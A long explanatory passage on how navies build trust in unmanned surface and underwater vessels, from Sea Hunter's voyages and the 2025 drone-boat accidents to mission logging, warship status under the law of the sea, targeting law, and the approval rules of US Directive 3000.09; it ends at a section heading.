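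The most valuable knowledge is how the vessel behaves when it cannot interpret its surroundings. It may stop, circle, speed up or continue unchanged, and people nearby need to know which to expect. Officers can also write orders that allow for a known reaction, for example by keeping a vessel out of shipping lanes if it tends to stop. Crews can learn these reactions only while they can see the vessel, so they have to learn them before the silent patrols.

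Sailors bring expectations from their earlier work. Patchin said that submarine officers train on a platform with a promised "99.999999999-percent reliability", and that the Navy could not afford this in an unmanned underwater vehicle. A submariner might therefore reject a vehicle that is good enough for its task. Captain Hank Adams, who led the equivalent squadron for surface vessels, expected no cultural trouble because young sailors would see the controls as "just another screen". But sailors who accept a machine easily may not question it when they should.

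### Widening authority in steps

A navy can use experience to gradually give a vessel more authority. Each step removes a safeguard, so the evidence should show that the vessel no longer needs that safeguard.

| Step | Who can still intervene | What should widen its authority | What should narrow it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed trials | Sailors aboard | The sailors rarely take over, and engineers can explain every time they did | A takeover that nobody can explain |
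| Escorted runs | People on a nearby ship | The vessel runs for as long as its planned mission without anyone boarding it | A fault that only a person aboard could repair |
| Supervised missions | An operator with a data link | It keeps its limits without correction, including when the link drops | A correction that prevented a collision or a forbidden crossing |
| Independent missions | Nobody until contact resumes | Its log and an outside record of its track both show that it kept its limits | An unexplained gap in the log, new software or unfamiliar waters |

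The escort's or operator's interventions matter more than the number of accidents. Suppose a vessel completes 50 supervised patrols without an accident, but the operator intervenes four times. Engineers replay the four encounters in a simulator and conclude that two would have ended in collisions without the operator. By that estimate, the vessel would have failed twice in 50 independent patrols, a rate of 4%, when the limit for the strait is less than 1%.

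A useful exercise before the last step is to run the vessel as if the link were down while a crewed ship follows and watches. The operator sends nothing unless somebody is in danger. This shows how the vessel performs on its own while people can still stop it.

Each grant of authority should cover a particular task, place and software version. The four qualification levels that Brutzman and colleagues proposed could define the tasks, and the steps above would determine how closely people supervise each one. Someone other than the officer who needs the vessel should decide when to move up a step. Authority is also easier to widen than to narrow, because a fleet that depends on independent patrols may have no crewed ships left to take over.

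### Sea Hunter's escorted voyage

The US Navy's record begins with an escorted voyage. Sea Hunter, a three-hulled, 132-foot vessel, reached Pearl Harbor from San Diego on 31 October 2018 and later sailed back. Its builder, Leidos, announced the voyage on 31 January 2019 as the first of its kind. The round trip was more than 8,300 km, according to The Diplomat's *US Navy's Anti-Submarine Drone Ship Sailed Autonomously From San Diego to Hawaii* (2019). No crew lived aboard, but personnel from an escort vessel made "very short-duration boardings" to check the electrical and propulsion systems, according to the announcement, which Seapower Magazine reproduced.

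At least one boarding involved more than a check. Fortune describes Leidos engineer Keith Crabtree and other staff crossing the swell in an inflatable boat to deal with a problem that arose on the way to Hawaii. A simple software fix solved it, and the ten-day return trip passed without incident.

The voyage to Hawaii showed that Sea Hunter could navigate across an ocean. It is less clear whether it could have done so without an escort, because a simple fault can end a mission when nobody can reach the computer. The uneventful return is better evidence, but it is one trip. TWZ's *Navy's Sea Hunter Drone Ship Has Sailed Autonomously To Hawaii And Back* points out that the announcement did not give the dates when the ship left San Diego and returned. Published accounts report only that people boarded "periodically" or "at times". They do not give the number of boardings, the figure that would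 matter most to an officer planning an unescorted voyage.

Leidos concluded that the technology was ready for "advanced mission testing". That was a fair conclusion, and more modest than some of the headlines.

### Exercises and a Pacific deployment, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Sea Hunter and its successor Seahawk joined crewed forces in a Pacific Fleet exercise, Unmanned Systems Integrated Battle Problem 21. The same year, Ranger, another Leidos-built vessel, test-fired a missile from a launcher on its deck. In 2023, the Navy sent four unmanned ships, including Sea Hunter and Seahawk, to the Western Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*.

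In these events, commanders practised finding uses for unmanned vessels, mostly as extra sensors, decoys or missile carriers for crewed ships. The events also showed that the vessels could operate far from home for longer than a trial lasts. But the Navy does not appear to have published how often people took control, how many hours the vessels ran with nobody aboard or what broke. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell which of the four steps the deployment belonged to. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Breaking Defense that everything before the 2026 carrier deployment had been "a matter of testing".

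In late June 2025, engineers from the Naval Information Warfare Center (NIWC) Atlantic launched Lightfish, a smaller, solar-powered boat, from South Carolina. It reached Portugal on 9 September. According to NIWC Atlantic, the team monitored it around the clock during the crossing. The trip is good evidence of the boat's endurance, but it does not show how the boat would manage without supervision.

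### The accidents of 2025

During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes video of the collision, in which the second boat approaches at high speed and apparently continues on its course afterwards.

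Weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing an autonomous boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the autonomous boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

According to Reuters, a person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error. The failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This is plausible because two programs can each pass their own tests and still fail to exchange messages correctly. However, the source was anonymous, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

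The towing accident is the more instructive of the two for people who work near these boats. People tend to trust a boat under tow because they think of it as switched off. Crews should confirm that the engine cannot start, preferably with a physical switch that software cannot override. The collision shows that a boat that stops safely by its own rules can become an obstacle for the next one, a problem that testing boats one at a time would not have revealed.

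Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the vessels. Neither side explained why. Nobody has published an investigation like the one into the Lake Erie collision. Other crews therefore do not know whether the second boat failed to detect the first, detected it and carried on, or was under a person's control, and each possibility would call for a different precaution.

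One of the boats in the collision was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which BlackSea makes. A year later, the Navy confirmed the first live-fire training exercise for that type (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). The Navy may well have fixed the fault by then, but outsiders cannot check.

### Rescues and the seven designs of 2026

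Drone boats got their best publicity from rescues. In June 2026, a Corsair built by Saronic picked up two US Army aviators who had come down in the sea near Oman and carried them to where a helicopter could collect them. According to *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026), the boat had been in the region only since March. By December, a Corsair had also rescued an F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz.

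People relied on these boats when lives were at stake, and the boats worked. This is stronger evidence of reliance than any questionnaire. How much it supports trust in the boats' autonomy depends on how much of each trip a person steered. A closely watched rescue also gives an officer little evidence of how a boat will behave during three days without contact.

Seven larger designs began sea trials in the summer. The Navy had asked for a medium unmanned surface vessel that could carry up to 25 metric tons of cargo for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, and chose the seven from about two dozen proposals. *Prototype Warfare* (2026), an article by Josh Richards in The Maritime Executive, reports that the trials were due to finish in December and that each company completing them would receive $15 million. In October, a court ordered the Navy to reconsider its decision to exclude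 another contender, Saildrone, but did not require it to delay the seven already chosen.

At 25 knots, a voyage of 2,500 miles takes 100 hours. Completing one shows that the engines can run hard for about four days, but not whether the vessel can recognise a fishing boat. A single voyage is also only weak evidence that the engines are reliable.

The Navy placed orders before the trials ended. On 29 September it announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium vessels at around $40 million each, or about $1.2 billion in total (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). Some builders had started building even earlier. Saronic already had three more hulls under construction in June, when its first was entering trials, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026).

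### Seahawk and the carrier

Seahawk's deployment with the *Theodore Roosevelt* strike group was the first time an unmanned vessel of this size joined ordinary operations. A Navy photograph caption in Plummer (2026), *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, records that staff aboard the carrier had trained with one of the Navy's unmanned vessel divisions on 19 April. The deployment's start date is uncertain. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that the carrier left San Diego on 8 October, while Naval Today reports late September. Leidos had said on 8 September that Seahawk was already operating with the group.

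Analysts expected the Navy to learn where the vessel should sail, how reliably ships could communicate with it and how often it would need fuel. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute think tank, noted that the vessel is slower than the carrier and could fall behind. The Navy would not tell Breaking Defense what it wanted to test.

An officer's trust depends most on where the vessel operates. Leidos says Seahawk operates within the strike group's communications and command framework, which makes this a supervised mission. If Seahawk stays close to the escorts, the deployment will teach crews a great deal about refuelling, signalling and keeping clear of each other, but it will add little to the case for sending a vessel over the horizon in radio silence unless the group practises that.

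### Squadrons, training and new commands

Small specialist units gain most of this experience first. According to ExecutiveGov, the Navy created Surface Development Squadron One in San Diego by renaming a squadron of Zumwalt-class destroyers, and gave it medium and large unmanned vessels such as Sea Hunter. Patchin's squadron did similar work underwater.

In 2020, Adams was preparing a shore control centre where sailors would supervise an unmanned vessel day and night during a voyage of several weeks. The watch would include junior officers trained in ship-handling and the COLREGs, and the programmers of the control software would sit beside them. Adams wrote a qualification for the sailors and standing orders for the watch. He planned to use the voyage to find out what the screens should show, how many people the centre needed and whether the training was right.

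Putting programmers and watchkeepers in the same room is a good idea because a sailor can ask at once why the vessel turned. But if a programmer explains every odd message, nobody learns whether the sailors could have understood it alone, so later watches should do without the programmers.

Both officers wanted the Navy to keep track of the people it had trained. A sailor might begin as an operator and return years later to supervise or inspect the next crew. Without a formal record of the skill, the Navy may next send the sailor to a ship with no unmanned vehicles, and the old crew loses what the sailor knew about how the vehicle behaves. The Navy now has Robotics Warfare specialists, and on 24 September 2026 it opened the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia as a headquarters for this work.

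The centre has to develop ways of fighting, train sailors, and field and test new technology, including where an enemy disrupts communications. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, wrote that robotic warfare "cannot remain the expertise of a small community" (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). If it does, the frigate's commanding officer may have to rely on the confidence of a few visiting specialists. Discussing Caudle's idea of a separate commander for unmanned systems, Martin told Breaking Defense that it might be best to leave the vehicles with the Navy's existing communities, so that all of them become familiar with the machines.

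On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together drone work across the armed forces, including the Navy, along with new career paths for drone operators. Vincent (2026) explained in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command needs legislation. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command in the meantime.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team's memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first working capability. The armed services were to receive direction on robotics careers by 4 December 2026, and the president was to receive a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

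A single command could spread lessons faster, since a fault that soldiers find in a control program may also affect boats. But Hegseth has said he wants rapid adoption and adaptation, and a headquarters judged on speed may find it awkward to reduce a vehicle's authority. The decision to return a vessel to a lower level of authority should rest with someone whose success does not depend on how many vessels are deployed.

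### Field early or prove first

Richards argues for putting prototypes into the fleet early. He writes that a long solo voyage tests the engineering, while repeated work beside destroyers, supply ships and Marines shows how commanders can use a vessel when communications degrade and which of the Navy's requirements were wrong. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security also approves of developing the vessels at the same time as the plans for using them. The example of the anchored underwater vehicle supports both views, because nobody would have written a requirement to address a problem they had not imagined.

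Servello (2026), in *The Navy Is Making Progress on Unmanned Vessels*, wants the Navy to move from experiments to routine use. He says continuing to treat experimentation as a strategy wastes time and money.

Others want more questions settled before navies field unmanned vessels. Draft legislation from the House Armed Services Committee would require the Navy to verify that it has a concept for using these vessels before it accepts any of them. The accidents of 2025 support this view. Early failures can do lasting damage to trust, so if a navy fields a poor version, its crews may refuse to use an improved one later.

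The disagreement is smaller than it looks if early fielding comes with narrow authority. A prototype can scout the empty bay, where a failure means losing one boat, while engineers collect evidence for the strait. Early fielding does not justify buying in quantity before the Navy has learned from the prototypes. The Navy can still change the software on its 30 vessels, but changing the hull or engine layout of a ship already under construction is slow and expensive.

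### Together or apart

A second dispute is over whether unmanned vessels should accompany crewed ships at all. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who leads the Pacific Fleet's surface force, wants to try a new pairing with each carrier strike group and "learn something different with every strike group" (Breaking Defense, *Navy to experiment with tailored force pairing with Theodore Roosevelt deployment*, 2026). He sees the next experiment as small reconnaissance boats working from littoral combat ships, light warships for coastal waters.

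Clark disagrees, based on wargames the Hudson Institute ran for the Navy. He told Janes that pairing manned and unmanned systems makes poor use of both. For example, a submarine stays hidden only if the unmanned vehicle beside it is equally hard to detect, and such a vehicle would be too expensive to lose. He accepts that an unmanned vessel could usefully carry extra missiles for a carrier group. Fabey (2026) described the institute's findings in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* while the full report was still pending.

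Clark's argument about how to win a battle may be right, but it assumes that vessels can be relied on alone, which a wargame cannot establish. Pairing a vessel with crewed ships is a better way to find out, because a crew can see what it does and send people across when it breaks. Vessels should therefore be paired with crewed ships while they build a track record, then separated for the tasks they perform reliably. Crews should bear in mind that a vessel may do well in company because the ships around it warn off fishing boats or supply its position, and that it loses this help when it sails alone.

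### How experience misleads

Officers tend to send a vessel where they already trust it, so its record consists mostly of easy missions. Suppose it completes 90 patrols in open water and ten in crowded straits, with one serious failure, which happens in a strait. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but an officer who needs a strait patrolled should consider its failure rate there, which is 10%.

A crew may find it harder to tell when a vessel has succeeded by luck. If the vessel fails to detect one small boat on each patrol, and an undetected boat leads to a collision one time in ten, it has a 59% chance of completing five patrols without a collision. The crew would then have seen five apparent successes, even though the vessel had missed a boat on every patrol.

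People also carry trust from one machine to another. Leidos reports that all its autonomous vessels and software have together logged more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation over more than a decade, according to Seapower Magazine's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). Seahawk has much the same hull form as Sea Hunter, but Leidos redesigned its mechanical and electrical systems, so Sea Hunter's engine hours give operators little reason to trust Seahawk's engines. Hours on a shared navigation program give them more reason to trust that program, provided that it has not changed much.

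Even at face value, 14,000 hours equals about 194 three-day patrols, fewer than the 299 failure-free patrols needed to show a failure rate below 1%. The company also does not define "safe" or say how often people intervened.

Experience in one sea may not apply in another. Altman (2026), in *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, reports that Ukraine has used drone boats very effectively, but mostly in the Black Sea, where it still has a coastline to launch from. A boat that only has to survive one night near its own coast can do without much of what a vessel needs for weeks in the Pacific.

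### Keeping and reading the log

A good mission log corrects many of these errors, because it records what happened on the patrols that seemed to go well. For the vessel in the strait it should include:

- the orders and the version of every program aboard
- the position according to each source, and any disagreement between them
- each contact, when the vessel first detected it and how close it came
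- every fault, fallback and human intervention
- samples of the original radar and camera data

The samples matter because a list of detected contacts cannot include the boats that the vessel missed. If someone ashore finds in the images an undetected, unlit boat that passed 40 metres away, a patrol that ended without a collision still provides useful evidence of a fault. Searching three days of images takes time, so reviewers could start with the most crowded hours and a random selection of the rest.

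Logs also let a squadron sort patrols by weather, traffic and software version, which would expose the one failure in ten straits. To do this, units must record events in the same way and share the records. The Navy's new centre is meant to send performance data quickly back to developers and program managers, according to Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026). Commanding officers need the data too. The frigate's captain would get more help from a page listing how this vessel, with this software, has behaved in similar waters than from a fleet-wide total of miles.

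Crews will record interventions honestly only if doing so does not count against them. An operator who expects blame for taking over may wait too long or leave the takeover out of the report. The system should therefore log each takeover automatically, and the squadron should treat early takeovers as good practice.

The worst failures may leave no log. If a squadron sends out 40 vessels and two sink, the logs from the other 38 may show no serious fault. Vessels that never return have to stay in the count, with the cause marked as unknown until somebody finds out what happened.

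## The law governing the vehicle and its weapons

Using a vessel in a crowded strait may be unlawful even if the vessel has an excellent record in such straits. Its legal status affects who may seize it, where it may go and whether it may attack. If it carries a weapon, the commanding officer must also know whether the law of armed conflict permits an attack and whether the officer's own government allows a machine to carry it out.

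### The definition of a warship

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry the outward marks of that state's warships. Its commander must be a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list, and its crew must be under regular military discipline. The United States has never joined the convention, but it accepts most of the navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

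An unmanned vessel can easily meet most of this definition. A navy can paint a number on the hull and assign the vessel to a named officer, and the article does not require that officer to be aboard. The crew requirement is harder to meet. On a narrow reading, a ship with nobody aboard has no crew and cannot be a warship. On a wider reading, sailors at consoles on the frigate can be the crew. The US Navy takes the wider view in the 2022 edition of its *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, accepting that a warship's commander and crew may work remotely.

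The history of the definition somewhat supports the wider reading. In 1856, European powers agreed to abolish privateers, private ships licensed by a government to attack enemy trade. A 1907 convention set conditions for turning merchant ships into warships, including a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew. These conditions ensured that a state answered for its armed ships and that the people who fought in them obeyed military law. A remote crew can satisfy both aims. But the drafters also assumed that somebody aboard could see a white flag or pull survivors from the water, which a remote crew can do only badly or not at all.

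The wider reading is convincing for a vessel that sailors steer or supervise, but weaker for the vessel in the strait, which nobody operates for three days. Supporters of that reading could cite submarines, which remain warships when they lose radio contact, though submarines have their crews aboard. No international court appears to have settled the question. A navy can easily strengthen its position by marking the vessel, naming its commander in writing and listing the sailors in its remote crew.

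The convention does not define "ship", and a small vehicle may not be one. Sea Hunter, at 132 feet, almost certainly is a ship, but a two-metre underwater glider that carries only its own sensors may be just a piece of equipment.

### What the status changes

| Right | Warship | Other government ship | Equipment that is not a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from other states in peacetime | Yes | Yes, if its work is solely governmental and non-commercial | Probably, as state property, but the rules are less settled |
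| Innocent passage through foreign territorial waters | Yes, though some states demand notice | Yes | Unclear, because the right belongs to ships |
| Seizing a pirate ship | Yes | Yes, with clear markings and authority | No |
| Attacking an enemy in war | Yes | No, on the traditional view | Only as a weapon of a warship or military aircraft |

Immunity means that other states may not board, search or seize the vessel. Government ships on non-commercial service have the same immunity on the high seas as warships, so it does not depend on the dispute about crews. When China took the US Navy's glider in 2016, the Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune" vessel and did not need to prove that it was a warship. Immunity gives a government grounds to demand a vehicle back, although it did not prevent that seizure or Iran's in 2022. In an armed conflict, immunity does not protect a military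 vessel from the enemy, who may capture or sink it.

Immunity also has limits in peacetime. If a warship ignores a coastal state's rules on passage, that state may require it to leave at once, and the warship's own state is responsible for any damage. An unmanned vessel may not understand an order to leave given by radio or loudspeaker. Its designers should at least make it able to recognise when it is being hailed, and the officer should decide beforehand whether it then withdraws.

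Ships of all states have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Passage stops being innocent if the ship gathers information that harms the coastal state's defence or security. A vessel that photographs naval traffic while crossing would probably lose the right. Submarines and other underwater vehicles must surface and show their flag. Some coastal states, despite US objections, demand notice or permission before a foreign warship enters, so a navy may find it awkward to insist that a small survey boat is a warship.

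In straits used for international navigation, ships usually have a broader right called transit passage, and submarines may stay submerged. But transit has to be continuous and quick, so it does not cover watching a strait for three days. The vessel should therefore patrol beyond the territorial limit, which is the legal reason for the 2-mile margin in its orders. If the engines fail and the current carries the vessel across the line, its government could plead an event beyond its control. That plea would be weaker if the officer had known the engines were unreliable.

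The right to attack depends most on warship status. By tradition, only warships and military aircraft may carry out attacks at sea, stop neutral merchant ships to search them, or enforce a blockade. A navy could avoid the dispute about crews by treating an armed unmanned vessel as a weapon of the frigate, because a weapon such as a torpedo does not need a captain. This comparison works for a boat sent from the frigate to hit a target an hour away, but it is strained for a vessel that spends three days looking for targets, and more so if the frigate has sunk and another ship has taken over. A navy that plans such missions would do better to commission the vessel as a warship and defend that status openly.

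### Legal review of a new weapon

Government lawyers should have reviewed the weapon before the officer's decision. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules.

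The reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines still prohibits torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing, and unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. No treaty applies the one-hour rule to an armed vessel drifting without power, but the danger to passing ships is similar, and a designer could sensibly make the vessel's weapons safe within the same time.

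Suppose the navy fits the vessel in the strait with a missile that frigates have carried for years. Lawyers have already reviewed the missile, but the software that chooses its targets is new, and they cannot judge it by inspecting the warhead. They need to know how often the software mistakes a ferry for a warship, in what weather, and how the testers measured this. If the test data come only from clear days in open water, the lawyers can approve the weapon only for those conditions.

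A software update can create the need for another review. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, so an outsider usually cannot tell what conditions a reviewer attached. The commanding officer should ask for those conditions, because a review establishes that the weapon has some lawful use, but not whether a particular attack is lawful.

### One target

Suppose the armed vessel's orders, written on Monday, permit it to sink an enemy minelayer expected in the strait. On Wednesday it detects a ship that matches the minelayer's description. The frigate is silent, so the vessel has to fire or hold fire under the permission it already has.

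The rules governing the vehicle and its weapons come from Additional Protocol I and customary law. The protocol's detailed rules on attack cover fighting at sea only where it may affect civilians on land. When one vessel attacks another, the same principles apply as customary law. An international group of lawyers and naval officers restated these principles in the *San Remo Manual* of 1994.

**Distinction** is the duty to attack only military targets. A minelayer is one, so the question is whether this ship is the minelayer. Suppose the software recognises 95% of minelayers and wrongly identifies 1% of other ships as minelayers. That sounds accurate. But if one minelayer and 200 other ships pass during the patrol, the software will on average make 0.95 correct identifications and 2 false ones. The chance that any one identification is right is

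0.95/(0.95 + 2) ≈ 32%.

If a second sensor with the same error rates must also agree, and the two sensors err independently, the chance rises to about 98%. No treaty specifies how certain an attacker must be. An officer who knew these figures could hardly justify allowing the vessel to fire based on a single sensor, even if that sensor's reported test accuracy was 99%.

Distinction also protects people who have stopped fighting. The vessel may not attack a minelayer that has surrendered. A crew can surrender by hauling down its flag, stopping its engines or taking to the lifeboats. If the vessel cannot recognise any of these signs, the officer should allow it to fire only where surrender before the attack is very unlikely, for example when the target is visibly laying mines.

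**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. This rule is hard to write as a constraint because both the harm and the advantage can change. Sinking a fully loaded minelayer on Monday could keep a strait open. By Wednesday the ship may have laid all its mines, so sinking it would prevent only a later trip. A small risk to a nearby fishing crew might be acceptable on Monday but excessive on Wednesday.

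The vessel cannot weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The officer can remove the need for it to do so by setting orders that leave no expected civilian harm to weigh. For example, the orders could forbid firing if any other vessel is within a chosen distance, such as 1,000 metres. This rules out some attacks that would be lawful, and it protects only boats that the vessel detects.

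The rule of **precautions** requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. How this applies to a vessel under radio silence is open to dispute. An officer could say that breaking silence was not practicable because it would have exposed the frigate, and a critic could reply that the officer chose a plan in which nobody could check the target.

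The need for verification should depend on the alternatives. If the vessel could track the minelayer for two hours while a brief signal went to a shore station, verification was feasible and the orders should have required it. If the minelayer would have closed the strait within ten minutes, verification may not have been feasible. In either case, the vessel must be able to call off the attack, for instance by steering the missile into the sea if a ferry appears from behind the target.

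The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures to search for and collect the shipwrecked after an attack. An uncrewed vessel can do little, but it can drop a life raft and report the survivors' position. The officer should allow it to break radio silence to make that report.

Lawyers and others disagree about when a person must make the judgement these rules require. The US *Law of War Manual* treats the law's obligations as duties of people, not of weapons. On that view, an officer can comply in advance by setting conditions so tight that any attack meeting them would be lawful. Opponents hold that a person must assess each attack on the facts at the time. The first view is persuasive when the target is a named ship in a small area over a few hours. It is less persuasive as the area, the period and the list of targets grow, because the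 officer is then approving attacks in circumstances that nobody has foreseen.

### Two underwater cases

Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an underwater vehicle may be out of contact even when nobody is jamming its signals or keeping radio silence. How much the loss of contact matters depends on the target.

A vehicle might search a known minefield and place a charge beside each mine it finds. A mine is plainly a military object. If the vehicle misidentifies something as a mine, it will usually blow up a rock or an oil drum, although destroying a pipeline or a communications cable would be serious. The main danger to people is to those in boats overhead. The officer can deal with most of these risks by excluding charted cables, delaying the explosion and closing the area to traffic.

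For a vehicle that waits on the seabed to torpedo enemy submarines, telling military from civilian targets is fairly easy, because few submarines are civilian. Telling an enemy submarine from a neutral or friendly one is much harder, because the vehicle must rely almost entirely on sound. A mistake could kill an entire crew and bring another country into the war. The officer can reduce the risk to friendly submarines by choosing an area they have orders to avoid, but a neutral navy has no reason to share its submarines' routes.

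The second vehicle is also hard to classify. The US Navy's Cold War Captor was a moored capsule that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine, and the Navy called it a mine. If the waiting vehicle counts as a mine, the 1907 convention may apply to it, but the main US policy on autonomous weapons does not.

### What the US directive requires

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January and does not cover mines, unarmed platforms or cyber tools. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

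All of these systems must meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. It quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgement for every weapon and setting. This flexibility is sensible, since a gun that shoots down missiles and a vessel that hunts ships need different controls, but it leaves an officer with no test for whether a particular plan falls short of the standard.

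The directive's other requirements are more specific.

- **Testing.** Realistic tests must include an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. A vessel out of contact cannot ask, so it has to stop.
- **Training.** The armed services must certify that operators can use the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Training must cover the limits of its autonomy, including what an enemy might do to it.
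- **Interfaces.** Trained operators must readily understand the controls, which should show what the system will do, what the operator must do and what state the system is in. The procedures for switching functions on and off must be clear.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers must review any weapon that the services intend to acquire or modify. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before use.

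The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It counts jamming, decoys and human error as causes of failure, along with faults in the machine. It does not set the acceptable level, so the people who approve a weapon must decide it.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it does not work as intended,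 although this is little help while a vehicle is on patrol without communications.

Whether the vessel needs approval depends on what it is allowed to do as well as on its hardware. The directive's categories would probably apply to the armed vessel as follows.

| What the vessel may do | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sink one minelayer that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Not required, if the system has no autonomous mode |
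| Sink any minelayer of a certain model | Autonomous | Required |
| Shoot down drones that attack it, while an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised | Not required |
| Shoot down drones that attack it, with the link lost | Autonomous | Probably required |
| Disable a boat's engine with a non-lethal microwave device | Autonomous, without lethal or physical force | Not required, but rules on non-lethal weapons apply |

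The exemption for shooting down drones covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vessels against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Both depend on an operator who can intervene. The operator cannot intervene if the vessel loses its link, so a gun that entered service under the first exemption should then switch itself off unless senior officials have approved it to fire without supervision.

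The directive also distinguishes between a particular target and a type of target. It accepts a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as a specific target group, but not a general class or a particular model. Just Security gives an example in which a drone swarm sets out to attack a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

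A flotilla is likely to scatter. An hour after an operator selects it, a boat travelling at 20 knots can be anywhere within 20 nautical miles, an area of more than 1,250 square nautical miles. The unmanned vessel might then attack a similar boat that no operator chose. It would be safer to end its permission to attack when it loses track of the original group, even though some real targets would escape.

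The *Defense Primer* describes senior review as applying to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. However, the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, and its wording should prevail. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, while the Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them. The Congressional Research Service's reading fits the text better, because the directive sets out a process for approving such weapons. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether any have gone through this process.

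Even after the senior officials approve a weapon, it needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside what they approved. A vessel approved for open ocean may therefore need a new review before it enters a crowded strait. Prototypes are also covered, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, however the Pentagon bought the system. Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so a navy that wants to field prototypes early has a reason to call a deployment an experiment.

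### Waivers and notice to Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review. The waiver covers only that review, so the directive's requirements to test the weapon, conduct a legal review, train its operators and obey the law of war still apply. A commander who receives a weapon under a waiver should still ask for the test report and the legal review, since fewer people have checked them.

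*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of such a waiver. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The committees learn of a waiver only after it is issued, so the weapon could be used in an attack before they know about it.

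Other laws require notice within 30 days of any change to the directive and a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. Section 1061 added legal reviews to the topics that report must cover.

### The update that the president ordered

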